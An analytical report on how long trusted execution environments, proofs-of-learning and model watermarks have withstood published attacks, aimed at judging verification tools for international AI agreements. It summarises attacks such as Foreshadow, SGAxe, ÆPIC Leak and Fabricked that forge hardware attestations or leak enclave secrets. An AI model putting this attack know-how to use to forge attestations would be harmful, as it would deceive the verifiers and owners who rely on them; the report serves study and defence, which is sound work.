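# How Quickly New Security and Verification Schemes Have Been Broken

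## What counts as a break, and how is survival time measured?

A verification scheme is a procedure for checking a claim that someone may have reason to fake. Computer scientists call the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. Such schemes already protect the keys to Blu-ray discs and private transactions on blockchains. Researchers in AI governance want states to use them to check that each other's data centres keep to agreed limits on training or running AI systems.

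No such agreement exists yet. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If one is signed, its inspectors will start with tools that nobody has used in practice. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks, from security features inside AI chips to whistleblower programmes, and warn that many of the technologies have yet to be "built or stress-tested". Sixteen months later, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, were still asking for further research and testing. There has been especially little research on attempts to cheat. *How to Catch a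 GPU* (2026), a survey of verification mechanisms, lists active concealment among the subjects it leaves under-investigated.

A government deciding whether to sign must still estimate the chance that a mechanism no determined opponent has ever attacked will be working in two years, or in five. Waiting to find out is expensive, because manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware-level flaws in chips they have already made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion. Testing first is slow, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that states may not have time for it if they begin only after a catastrophe.

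A new mechanism has no track record, so an estimate of how long it will survive has to come from similar mechanisms. Trusted execution environments, proofs-of-learning and model watermarks are reasonable candidates. Each is meant to let an outsider check something about a computer or model that somebody else controls, and researchers have published attacks on all three.

### What the three schemes do

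A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that is meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner and operating system. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, does this with enclaves, which are regions of memory that the processor encrypts and closes to all other software. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. A remote user can rely on this protection only if they can check that it is really there, and remote attestation lets them do so. The processor computes a fingerprint of the protected code and signs a report containing it with a secret attestation key, and the remote user checks the signature. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX Applications* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) explains that the user learns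 which code and data are inside, that nobody has tampered with them, and the hardware's version and security patch level. All of this depends on trusting Intel not to collude with the machine's owner. Attestation should catch any false claim that a machine is running the agreed program inside genuine protected hardware.

A proof-of-learning is a training log that an outsider can spot-check. Training a model takes many small steps, each of which uses a batch of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the prover save the weights at regular checkpoints and record which data went into each step. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, reruns the steps that follow and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log. Chips and software libraries add small random differences, so the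 two never match exactly, and the verifier accepts any result within a tolerance fixed beforehand. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only a selection. In the original design, these are the largest changes in each pass through the data. The scheme is meant to catch a prover who falsely claims to have done the training. Jia and colleagues had in mind ownership disputes over stolen models, as well as cases where hired workers might return results they had never computed.

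A model watermark is a hidden mark in a model's weights or behaviour that lets its origin be checked later. It is meant to expose a thief who claims a stolen model as their own work. The developer embeds a message in the model and keeps a secret key. To check a suspect model, the developer uses the key to extract a message and counts how many of its bits match the original. If the count is above a set threshold, the suspect model is treated as a copy or a descendant. Some schemes need the suspect model's weights for this, while others need only its answers to chosen inputs. *SoK*, a systematic test of such schemes by Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), sets two conditions for a sound check: the mark must persist in models derived from the marked one, and independently trained models must not appear to carry it.

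### Partial and full breaks

Security researchers use "broken" for anything from a small leak to complete forgery. This report separates full breaks from partial ones by whether the attack can produce a wrong verdict, since verifiers need to know that. A full break is a published attack that makes the verifier accept a false claim or fail to accept a true one, using no more resources than the scheme was meant to withstand. A partial break defeats some other property the scheme was meant to have, without causing wrong verdicts.

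For a TEE, a full break means that the verifier accepts a forged attestation. Extracting the attestation key is enough, since anyone who holds it can sign any report. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study of attacks on SGX, describes a research team that extracted the attestation keys from an out-of-date Intel machine and signed its own reports. The team then ran the protected part of PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, outside SGX, and the service that issues disc keys accepted the forged reports and sent the keys. Many attacks achieve less. An online review, *risk analysis of intel sgx and other tees*, compares Plundervolt, which recovered secret keys by causing errors in an enclave's calculations, with SGAxe, which in 2020 leaked the keys needed to forge attestations. By this criterion, Plundervolt is a partial break and SGAxe a full one. The review adds that a well-engineered version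 of Plundervolt could plausibly have compromised attestation too, so a partial break is often a sign that a full one may be possible.

Anyone can produce a valid proof-of-learning by doing the training, so a full break is a proof that the verifier accepts and that took less work than honest training. The first published attack was disputed. Zhang and colleagues claimed to have produced false proofs with little work, but the scheme's designers replied that the attack assumed the prover could choose the spacing between checkpoints, which the verifier controls. Fang, Jia and colleagues reported in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that the attack failed on one of the standard image datasets when they cut the spacing from 100 steps to 10. By that account, the attack was a partial break. The designers had an interest in that conclusion, but several of them later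 broke the scheme themselves. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) presented false proofs in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the work of the earlier ones, so this was clearly a full break.

A watermark is fully broken when an attacker removes it, keeps the model useful and spends less than retraining would have cost. The last two conditions exclude attacks that gain a thief nothing, such as scrambling the weights, which destroys the model along with the watermark, or spending as much as retraining would cost. Lukas and colleagues apply much the same tests, measuring usefulness by accuracy on held-out data, but they require the cost to be small compared with retraining. An attack that costs 80 per cent as much as retraining would therefore meet the definition used here but not theirs. Detecting a watermark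 without being able to remove it is a partial break.

### Attacks the designer never promised to stop

Every scheme comes with a threat model, the designer's statement of which attackers and which kinds of access it should withstand. Intel's threat model for SGX is ambitious in that it includes an attacker who controls the operating system and can read or alter the memory chips. But it excludes side channels, which are clues such as timing or memory access patterns that can reveal a secret. Intel left those to whoever writes the enclave. In *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks*, Schwarz and Gruss point out the imbalance: the attacker may have full control of the machine, while the enclave's defences run with an ordinary program's privileges. Kisand and Randmets note that memory encryption on newer Intel chips does not cover certain physical attacks,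 including replay, in which the attacker feeds old encrypted data back to the processor.

A vendor can correctly say that its product never claimed to stop such an attack, but the attack still matters to a treaty verifier because the prover would own the building, the power supply and the machines. Baker and colleagues list this control over the chips' surroundings among the inherent problems of relying on chip security. Proof-of-learning was also designed against a different adversary from the one a treaty verifier would face. Jia and colleagues considered a thief who has the finished model and the training data but lacks the random choices made during training, whereas a state that cheats on its own declaration would have made those choices itself.

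An attack that the designer excluded from the threat model still counts as a break for a verifier whose prover could carry it out. It may not count where inspectors have blocked the access it needs, for instance with cameras around the servers. The record should give the date of the first full break inside the threat model and, if different, the date of the first full break by any route.

### Choosing a clock

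Even after the breaks are classified, a scheme's survival time depends on which start and end points are used. The start can be when the designers publish the scheme, when a product using it goes on sale, or when somebody first relies on it for something serious. The end can be when the first partial break is found, when the first full break is found, when the public learns of a break, or when someone uses a break to cheat in the real world.

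The maker of Seal, an invented chip, publishes the design in January 2019 and starts selling the chip in January 2020. In June 2020 a university group reads some of the secrets inside but cannot forge Seal's attestations. An inspectorate adopts Seal in September 2021. In May 2022 another group extracts the attestation key and tells the maker privately, and in January 2023 it publishes its findings. The maker completes its repair in July 2023, and nobody is ever caught cheating.

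| Clock starts | First partial break (June 2020) | Full break found (May 2022) | Full break published (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design published (January 2019) | 1 year 5 months | 3 years 4 months | 4 years |
| Chip on sale (January 2020) | 5 months | 2 years 4 months | 3 years |
| First serious use (September 2021) | already past | 8 months | 1 year 4 months |

Unless otherwise qualified, survival time means the time from a product's release, or from publication for a scheme that exists only on paper, to the first published full break. The starting points differ because outsiders can attack a published method immediately but must wait to buy a chip. By this measure Seal survived three years, although a critic could say it fell in five months and its maker could say it stood for four years, both using accurate dates. The inspectorate had eight months of sound service, followed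 by eight months in which somebody knew how to deceive it without its knowledge.

The SGX attack *ÆPIC Leak* had a silent interval of about eight months, from its discoverers' report to Intel on 5 December 2021 to public disclosure on 9 August 2022, according to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. The danger continued after disclosure because code for the attack was in circulation and Intel's attestation service kept accepting unpatched machines to give manufacturers time to send out updates. Trust recovery, which means patching a broken TEE and making attestation reject unpatched machines (Intel calls it TCB recovery), came on 29 November 2022, sixteen weeks after disclosure and nearly a year after the private report. Intel had originally planned it for March 2023.

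The time from break to repair therefore needs to be measured separately, and a verifier has some control over it. Secret Network, a blockchain that stored a master decryption key in SGX enclaves, stopped admitting new machines on 4 October 2022, three days after researchers warned it and eight weeks before Intel's fix. By contrast, PowerDVD kept accepting out-of-date machines because its users would not tolerate constant updates. Some damage remains even after a repair, as Secret Network could not guarantee the privacy of its past transactions. A treaty verifier would likewise have to doubt every report that a vulnerable machine had signed before the fix.

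Real-world misuse is nearly useless as a measure of survival time, even though it looks like the most relevant end point, because people who cheat successfully do not publish what they did. The researchers who broke into Secret Network, for example, could not establish whether anyone had done it before them.

### Schemes that are still standing

On the misuse clock, Seal has no end date. It lasted at least until the record stops, so statisticians would call it a censored observation, meaning that its minimum survival time is known but its total is not. Leaving such cases out makes the average too low. Suppose five schemes appeared together four years ago. Three fell after six, twelve and eighteen months, and two still stand. The three failures average one year, but that average leaves out the two schemes that lasted longest. Counting the survivors as if they had fallen today would also be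 wrong, since they may last much longer. The median is safer because it is eighteen months, when the third of the five schemes fell, however long the two survivors last.

A scheme may also remain unbroken because nobody has tried hard to break it. Lukas and colleagues complain that watermark designers had tested each scheme in isolation against a small set of attacks. Surviving four years with little testing is weaker evidence of security than surviving four years of steady attack, but both appear as four years in a table of survival times.

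Any rate also depends on which past cases are counted. Forecasters call these cases the reference class, and there is no neutral way to choose them. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features as "mixed at best", citing researchers on small budgets who got past the defences of leading companies. They also cite the iPhone, where public methods of defeating the secure start-up process were common in the early to mid 2010s but now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. A verifier who takes SGX as the model for a new chip will expect a break sooner than one who takes the iPhone. A new treaty mechanism could have hardware as complicated as a commercial processor's but, at first, no more outside scrutiny than an academic prototype, so it could reasonably be placed in either class.

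## How long did Intel SGX withstand attack?

Intel shipped the first processors with SGX in 2015. In August 2018, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted a machine's attestation key and used it to forge reports. This was the first published full break of SGX, about three years after its release. Intel repaired SGX, but researchers published further extractions of attestation keys in 2020 and 2022, so each repaired version lasted about two years.

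### Intel's promise and the attestation chain

Intel's documentation stated that "enclave memory cannot be read or written from outside the enclave", whatever privileges the outside software had. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) quotes this guarantee and describes an attack that broke it. Developers using SGX had to trust only the processor, its microcode (low-level instructions inside the chip, which Intel can update) and a few enclaves that Intel wrote and signed. SGX treated everything else on the machine as hostile, including the operating system and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer).

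The processor protected enclave data in two ways. It encrypted the data before sending them to the memory chips, and it returned a dummy value when anything outside an enclave tried to read it. But the data were unencrypted in the processor's caches and registers, and most of the later attacks took them from there.

Attestation depends on a chain of keys. Intel gives each SGX processor a random secret at manufacture and keeps no copy. The processor derives sealing keys from this secret, and enclaves use them to encrypt data so that it can be stored safely on an ordinary disk. One of Intel's enclaves obtains the machine's attestation key from Intel, and SGX seals the key so that only another Intel enclave, the quoting enclave, can decrypt it. The quoting enclave signs the machine's reports with this key. The remote user forwards each signed report, called a quote, to Intel's attestation service,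 which checks the signature and returns a status such as "trusted" or "out of date".

Because of this arrangement, an attacker who could read the quoting enclave's memory could forge attestations by obtaining its sealing key, unsealing the attestation key and signing any report. Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues point out in *SGAxe* (2020) that only the attestation key distinguishes a genuine enclave from a malicious simulator.

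Intel's privacy protections made a leaked key more useful to an attacker. SGX used a group signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID. Each signature shows that some machine in a group signed the report, but not which one. In the scheme's anonymous mode, a key from one computer could produce signatures for a group of millions of processors. By default, Intel recommended a different mode that lets a verifier tell whether two reports came from the same machine. A treaty inspector counting machines would also want that mode.

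### The attacks from 2015 to 2023

All the attacks below run as software and need no equipment beyond the computer itself. The physical attacks WireTap and Battering RAM came later.

| Made public | Attack | Access needed | Assumption that failed | Type of break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Page-fault and cache side channels | Control of the operating system, or a program sharing the processor | Hiding the contents of memory is enough, even if an attacker can see which parts an enclave uses | Partial |
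| August 2018 | Foreshadow | An ordinary program; control of the operating system improves the success rate | Outside code can never work with enclave data, even for an instant | Full |
| December 2019 | Plundervolt | Administrator rights | The processor calculates correctly at any voltage that software can set | Partial |
| January 2020 | CacheOut | Administrator rights | Overwriting the processor's internal buffers clears out enclave data | Partial |
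| By June 2020 | SGAxe | Administrator rights | A fully patched machine keeps its attestation key secret | Full |
| August 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | Administrator rights | Reading an undefined hardware address reveals nothing | Full |
| 2023 | Downfall | A program on the same processor | Data in the registers used for bulk calculations stay private | Partial |

The earliest attacks worked because the operating system still managed the enclave's memory. It could make a page unavailable and detect when the enclave tried to access it, which located the enclave's reads and writes to within four kilobytes. Cache attacks narrowed this to 64 bytes. Neither method revealed the data directly, but if a program's path depends on each bit of a key, its pattern of memory accesses can reveal the key. Developers were supposed to prevent this by writing code whose memory accesses did not depend on secret data.

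Foreshadow required no mistake by the developer. Modern processors save time by starting instructions before they have finished checking whether those instructions are allowed. If a check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache that an attacker can detect by timing memory accesses. Meltdown, an earlier attack of this kind, had failed against SGX because the processor supplied a dummy value instead of the real data. Van Bulck and colleagues found that the processor did so only after an earlier permission check had succeeded. When that check failed, the processor could briefly work with the real data if they were in the cache closest to its core. SGX's own procedure for moving enclave pages in and out of memory put data in that cache, so the attack worked even when the victim enclave was not running.

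Using the extracted key, the team convinced a remote party that a genuine enclave was running when the code was outside SGX and under the team's control. According to the Foreshadow researchers' website, the group at KU Leuven in Belgium told Intel about the flaw on 3 January 2018, and a second team, which had found it independently, reported it on 23 January. The public learned of it on 14 August.

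Plundervolt let an attacker with administrator rights use the processor's voltage-adjustment feature to lower the voltage during an enclave's calculation, cause an error and work out a secret key from the faulty result. Memory encryption did not prevent this, because the errors happened inside the processor. Three academic teams found the flaw separately, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Issues Fix for 'Plundervolt' SGX Flaw* (2019). The Hacker News (2019) reported that Intel's fix locked the voltage to its default setting. *SGX.Fail*, the full paper behind *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, notes that Plundervolt could also cause errors in the instruction that prepares reports for signing, a possible route to a full break.

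By late 2019 Intel had responded to several leaks by having the processor overwrite its internal buffers whenever it left an enclave. CacheOut got around this by moving enclave data back into a buffer after the overwrite. Its discoverers told Intel in October 2019 and, by agreement with Intel, published their first results on SGX on 27 January 2020. Intel planned to release the fix on 9 June, more than four months after the flaw became public. SGAxe then used CacheOut to take the attestation key from a machine with every available countermeasure installed. A "trusted" status from Intel's service could therefore mean only that the machine had the fixes Intel had released by then.

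ÆPIC Leak was a simpler attack. On most of Intel's tenth- to twelfth-generation chips, reading an undefined part of the interrupt controller's address range returned leftover data from the processor's caches. The researchers' website describes the flaw as an architectural bug, meaning that the processor returned the data directly and the attacker didn't have to infer it from faint timing signals. Pietro Borrello, one of the discoverers, told SecurityWeek that the attack could copy all of an enclave's memory in less than a second. In *ÆPIC Leak* (2022), Borrello, Kogler and colleagues extracted attestation keys within a few seconds. They concluded that, in the short term, users could only disable the faulty interface or stop relying on SGX. Intel rated the flaw medium severity.

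Downfall leaked data from the registers that processors use for bulk calculations, including encryption. *SGX.Fail* records that leak but no extracted attestation key, so on the published evidence Downfall was a partial break. Intel patched seven of the eight processor families in the paper's table, but not Skylake, the original SGX generation, which it no longer supported. A verifier can therefore never accept a Skylake machine as fully repaired.

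### Did Foreshadow fall inside the threat model?

Intel could argue that SGX survived much longer, because its threat model excludes side channels. The SGAxe paper quotes Intel's statement that "SGX does not defend against this adversary". Foreshadow used a side channel to carry the stolen data out, and SGAxe also depended on one. Without these two attacks, the first full break is ÆPIC Leak in August 2022, and SGX survived about seven years.

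Three years is the better figure for how long SGX withstood attack. Leaving side channels to developers makes sense only when developers can defend against them. They could do nothing about Foreshadow, because it worked on flawless code and on enclaves that were not running. Foreshadow also broke the plain promise in Intel's documentation, and Intel itself issued the fix.

Another defence of SGX is that Foreshadow exposed a bug in particular chips, not a flaw in the idea of SGX. Anjuna, a company that helps customers run software in SGX, quotes the Foreshadow paper as saying that the attack does not undermine SGX's architectural design. This is a reason for chip designers to keep working on enclaves, but it is little help to a verifier, who has to rely on the chips already installed in the prover's data centre.

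Some attacks that SGX's threat model excludes would matter a great deal under a treaty. *SGX.Fail* lists VoltPillager, a 2021 attack that caused errors like Plundervolt's by controlling the voltage from outside the processor. Someone who owns the building and the machines could carry it out. Intel's fix for Plundervolt locked the software control over voltage but did not secure the electrical connection. *SGX.Fail* marks VoltPillager as outside the threat model and gives no patch date for any processor family.

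### Eight processor families

How long SGX withstood attack can also be measured separately for each processor family. *SGX.Fail* lists the launch year of eight families and the attacks that affected each. The table below shows the time from launch to the first attack that leaked enclave data. It omits Plundervolt and the power-monitoring attacks, which recover secrets by other means.

| Processor family | Launch year listed | First attack leaking enclave data | Years |
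|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake | 2015 | Foreshadow, 2018 | 3 |
| Kaby Lake | 2016 | Foreshadow, 2018 | 2 |
| Coffee Lake | 2017 | Foreshadow, 2018 | 1 |
| Coffee Lake Refresh | 2018 | Buffer leaks and a graphics flaw, 2019 | 1 |
| Whiskey Lake | 2019 | Buffer leaks and a graphics flaw, 2019 | 0 |
| Comet Lake | 2020 | CrossTalk, 2020 | 0 |
| Ice Lake | 2021 | MMIO Stale Data and ÆPIC Leak, 2022 | 1 |
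| Rocket Lake | 2021 | MMIO Stale Data and ÆPIC Leak, 2022 | 1 |

The average is 1.1 years and the median is one year. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting one calendar year from another. A zero could mean anything from a few days to almost twelve months, and a one could mean anything up to nearly two years.

Two of the launch years are also doubtful, because the same paper dates the Plundervolt patches for Comet Lake and Ice Lake to the last quarter of 2019, before either family's listed launch. If both were already on sale in 2019, Comet Lake lasted one year and Ice Lake three, which raises the average to 1.5 years and leaves the median at one. Sources also disagree on a smaller point, whether Foreshadow affected Coffee Lake. The Foreshadow researchers' website names only Skylake and Kaby Lake among the Core processors that Intel confirmed as affected. If Coffee Lake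 was not affected, it lasted two years, until 2019.

Leaking enclave data is also a less complete break than forging an attestation. Foreshadow did not affect Coffee Lake Refresh or Whiskey Lake, but SGAxe's method did in 2020. Counted to that full break, Coffee Lake Refresh lasted two years and Whiskey Lake one, instead of one and zero when counted to the first data leak. On Comet Lake, CrossTalk could leak sealing keys, which put the attacker one step from the attestation key.

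The eight rows come from only four rounds of discovery. Foreshadow accounts for the first three rows, the 2019 leaks for the next two, CrossTalk for the sixth and the 2022 disclosures for the last two. All the families shared the same SGX design and inherited much of their internal circuitry from earlier chips, so one discovery could affect several of them on the same day. The rows therefore contain far less information than eight separate trials would.

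For the same reason, the drop from three years to two to one at the top of the table is not evidence that attackers were getting faster. The three families launched a year apart and fell to the same attack. Later families were also at a disadvantage because researchers already had working methods and tools from attacking earlier ones. Whiskey Lake went on sale with weaknesses that researchers were about to publish or had just published.

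Intel made progress between generations. Coffee Lake Refresh and its successors were immune to Foreshadow, and Ice Lake was unaffected by all five data-leaking attacks in the paper's table published between 2018 and 2020. If Ice Lake did go on sale in 2019, it lasted as long as the original Skylake, even though attackers had much more experience by then.

### How long repairs took

Repairing SGX requires a BIOS update rather than an ordinary software update, because the processor derives its attestation-related keys before the operating system starts. If the operating system loads new microcode later, the machine gains some protection but still reports its old security version, so it does not regain its trusted status. Each manufacturer has to check the BIOS update for each product, since a faulty update can damage the motherboard. Owners usually have to install it themselves.

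*SGX.Fail* surveyed every BIOS update that could be found from six large manufacturers, looking for the first fix on each product for six SGX vulnerabilities. The median manufacturer had updates available for half of its products 52 days after public disclosure. HP took 25 days to reach that point and Lenovo took 125. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every product that could receive a patch had one by the end of the survey. They also measure when an update became available, and many owners would have installed it later or never.

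By comparison, Microsoft released its own updates for three of the six vulnerabilities within a week of disclosure, and its slowest took 83 days. Those updates reduced the danger on Windows machines but could not restore a machine's attestation status.

Trust recovery took even longer. On 29 November 2022, Intel's service began rejecting machines that had not been patched against ÆPIC Leak. By then, someone outside Intel had known how to extract attestation keys for 359 days, and the method had been public for 112 days. Intel had moved the date up only after the *SGX.Fail* researchers disclosed their findings, and trust recovery for some popular servers and desktops still did not come until January 2023.

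An earlier date would have shut out more honest owners whose manufacturers had not yet supplied an update. A treaty verifier would face the same choice after every break. It could refuse reports from unpatched machines and lose the ability to monitor much of what it was supposed to, or keep accepting reports that a cheat could forge.

### Two products that failed during the delay

Secret Network had offered private transactions since September 2020, and its cryptocurrency was worth about $150 million in total by October 2022. Every participating machine held a copy of the same master key, so an attacker who compromised just one machine could read everyone's transactions.

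The network's users believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect them because the documentation required server hardware and the attack's original paper had not covered any suitable server chips. The *SGX.Fail* team bought an HPE server with a newer Rocket Lake processor, joined the network using the ordinary instructions and extracted the master key. Intel's service still rated the machine as trusted. The network also accepted ordinary PCs, contrary to its documentation.

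An attacker who registered a vulnerable machine between 9 August 2022 and 4 October 2022, when Secret Network froze registration, could keep the encrypted master key and extract it later, even after Intel's repair. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports the developers' estimate that 4 per cent of machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. The estimate leaves out attackers who deliberately avoided leaving a registration record. Secret Network later moved to a new master key to protect future transactions. The flaw did not let anyone steal ordinary funds, because the network had never relied on SGX to keep its ledger correct.

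PowerDVD, the only PC software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, took longer to fail. The researchers extracted its disc keys by using Foreshadow, by then a well-known attack, on an unpatched Skylake laptop processor. They then played an unmodified disc in a different program on a Linux computer without SGX support. PowerDVD's customers were unlikely to move to safer hardware, because Intel had dropped SGX from its eleventh- and twelfth-generation consumer chips, leaving them dependent on aging machines.

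Intel had a fix for Foreshadow, and its attestation service correctly reported the machine as out of date, but PowerDVD's key server accepted the machine anyway. A full break can therefore remain usable for years after the vendor has fixed it if the verifier still accepts out-of-date machines.

There is little evidence that criminals have used any of these attacks. Anjuna said there were no known attacks or breaches using Plundervolt, but it has a commercial interest in confidence in SGX and was writing about only that attack. Secret Network had played down the danger in its technical paper, saying that most attacks on trusted execution environments happen in research laboratories. Misuse would also be hard to detect, because Foreshadow leaves no trace in typical log files and an attacker who controls the operating system can alter the logs. Kisand and Randmets warn that automated tools for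 exploiting such vulnerabilities are already in circulation.

### AEX-Notify, a defence that researchers later broke

Countermeasures can also be judged by how long they withstand attack. Many attacks on SGX relied on interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task to handle another. A tool called SGX-Step let attackers interrupt an enclave after every instruction. By counting the interrupts, they could tell how many instructions the enclave had executed, and so which path it had taken through its code.

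Intel responded with AEX-Notify, an optional feature that runs a short protective routine whenever an enclave resumes after an interrupt. The routine loads the data and code that the next instruction will need, so that the instruction finishes too quickly for an attacker to interrupt it reliably. It also adds a random delay about half the time. The design was meant to prevent an attacker from telling whether an interrupt had landed during the routine or after it. AEX-Notify's designers considered attacks based on probability but judged them impractical because they would require breaking this guarantee.

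Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) broke AEX-Notify in *AEX-NStep*. They ran a second program on the enclave's processor core and measured how the two competed for the core's resources. From this they could tell how far the protective routine had got and discard the interrupts that landed too early. For one type of instruction, 45 per cent of the interrupts they kept had advanced the enclave by exactly one step. AEX-Notify still prevented reliable single-stepping, but the attackers no longer needed single-stepping to be reliable.

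In one test, the researchers recovered a six-letter secret from a program that compared strings carelessly. With AEX-Notify on, this took about 3.5 million interrupts and eight hours of computing. Without it, the same attack needed 73 interrupts and finished in under a second. In a second test, they recovered a private signing key by observing 922,933 signatures over five hours and 42 minutes, followed by two minutes of calculation. AEX-Notify made the first attack much slower, but a state that owns the machine can easily wait eight hours.

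An updated version of the Kisand and Randmets review mentioned Intel's AEX-Notify defence in January 2024, and Dutly and colleagues published their attack on it in October 2025, so the defence survived for at least 21 months. The break was partial, because the researchers did not extract an attestation key and both targets contained code whose behaviour depended on its secrets. The attack also required hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core. Intel advises owners to switch hyper-threading off in response to related flaws. Attestation can confirm that it is off, so a verifier could require this if the prover accepted slower machines.

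## Did later trusted execution environments last longer?

Later systems resisted software attacks for longer than SGX did, but they have done no better against attackers who can open the server. Foreshadow broke SGX about three years after SGX was released. AMD's SEV-SNP lasted about four and a half years before researchers published a software attack that forged its attestations, and Intel's TDX had apparently gone almost four years without one as of November 2026. With physical access, however, researchers extracted SEV-SNP's attestation keys five months after its launch, and in September 2026 another team forged a TDX attestation using a device built from $159 of parts.

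### What each generation added

SGX's successors protect whole virtual machines. On a cloud server, a program called the hypervisor, which the server's owner controls, runs many virtual machines side by side. A confidential virtual machine is supposed to stay private and intact even if someone uses the hypervisor to attack it.

AMD's first version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), did little more than encrypt the virtual machine's memory. TechPowerUp reported that SEVered, an attack by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, let a rogue administrator get around this encryption. The hypervisor still controlled which page of memory the virtual machine found at each address, so it could switch pages to make the virtual machine's own web server send out decrypted data.

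SEV-ES, the next version, also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine paused. SEV-SNP then added a table recording the owner of each page of memory, which was meant to stop the hypervisor from switching or altering pages. Intel's TDX instead placed a signed firmware module between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 extended protection from the main processor to the graphics processor (GPU), where most AI computation happens.

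| System | Launch | What it added | First partial break | First full break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV | June 2017 | Encrypted memory for a whole virtual machine | May 2018 (SEVered) | August 2019, through altered firmware |
| AMD SEV-ES | August 2019 | Encrypted registers | May 2020 (code injection) | August 2021, with physical access |
| AMD SEV-SNP | March 2021 | Protection against tampering by the hypervisor | August 2021 (leak through repeated ciphertext) | August 2021, with physical access; October 2025, by software |
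| Intel TDX | January 2023 | Intel firmware that controls the virtual machine's memory | April 2024 (Heckler) | October 2025, with physical access |
| Nvidia H100, confidential mode | 2023, for early users | Protection for work on the GPU | No clear earlier case | October 2025, with physical access to the host |

The launch dates are those of the first processors with each feature. At first, Intel offered TDX only through selected cloud companies, so most outside researchers had to wait longer to test it.

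The first two rows are a poor test of whether designers learned from SGX. AMD says that SEV-ES's threat model never included a fully malicious hypervisor. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) did not test its attack on SEV or SEV-ES, because neither guarantees the integrity of the virtual machine and specialists widely regard both as insecure by design. SEV-SNP and TDX are closer to SGX, since both are supposed to withstand hostile software on the host.

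In the physical attack of August 2021, researchers in Berlin disturbed the voltage of AMD's security processor, which manages SEV and sits on the same chip as the main processor. This let them run their own code on it and extract the keys used for its attestations. Someone who did this to one chip could then forge attestation reports without physical access to any other machine. AMD excludes physical attacks, so by its standard the first break would be the software attack of October 2025.

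### Taking over a machine after it passes attestation

AMD claimed that SEV-SNP prevented all attacks on a virtual machine's integrity. Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues (2024) contradicted this with CacheWarp, an attack they made public in November 2023. It discards recent changes to a virtual machine's data, so the program inside continues with older values. For example, undoing a program's record that a password was wrong may let the attacker in.

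In April 2024, Heckler abused the interrupts that a hypervisor has to send to its virtual machines. It sent unexpected ones that changed values the software was using, which was enough to get past login checks on both SEV-SNP and TDX. TDXdown followed in October 2024. Intel had built a detector into TDX to stop hypervisors from interrupting a virtual machine after every instruction, and TDXdown evaded it by slowing the processor down.

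The CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, where most of the CacheWarp team worked, disclosed another attack on SEV-SNP, called StackWarp, in January 2026. It uses an undocumented control bit to shift the stack pointer, which tells a program where its working data are. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the attack could recover a private key from a single faulty signature and run code with full privileges inside the virtual machine. The attacker needs control of the host and a second program running on the same processor core, so switching off hyper-threading helps, as it did with AEX-Notify. AMD had released most of its fixes in July and October 2025, before the disclosure.

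These are partial breaks, because none of them forged an attestation. But that distinction matters less for a confidential virtual machine than it did for PowerDVD's disc keys. An attestation normally describes the software that the virtual machine started with. If the hypervisor takes control an hour later, the attestation is still genuine, but the machine no longer does what the verifier expects. A state could start the agreed monitoring program, pass the check and then change what the program does. A verifier concerned about this should date SEV-SNP's failure to CacheWarp, two years and eight months after launch, which is slightly less time than SGX lasted before Foreshadow.

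### Fabricked and later forgeries

In October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published RMPocalypse, the first software attack known to have forged SEV-SNP attestations. It corrupted the page-ownership table while the processor was setting it up. AMD issued a fix, but the same group had already found another way to interfere with the table.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacked the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between its cores, memory and other devices. The motherboard's firmware configures part of this network every time the server starts, because the details vary from board to board. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so the security processor is supposed to check the result. The researchers altered the firmware so that the security processor's writes went to the wrong place. The ownership table was therefore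 never properly set up, but the security processor did not detect this and SEV-SNP started as usual. The hypervisor could then read and change protected memory, and the researchers could make a malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one.

Fabricked requires control of the hypervisor and the firmware, and AMD had promised protection against both. The attacker needs no physical access or code inside the victim's virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about it in August 2025, and it became public in April 2026, when AMD published patches for its Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server chips. The Zen 5 chips, AMD's newest, had gone on sale in October 2024, so they lasted at most eighteen months. That is only a little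 better than SGX's processor families, which lasted a median of one year before their first data leak.

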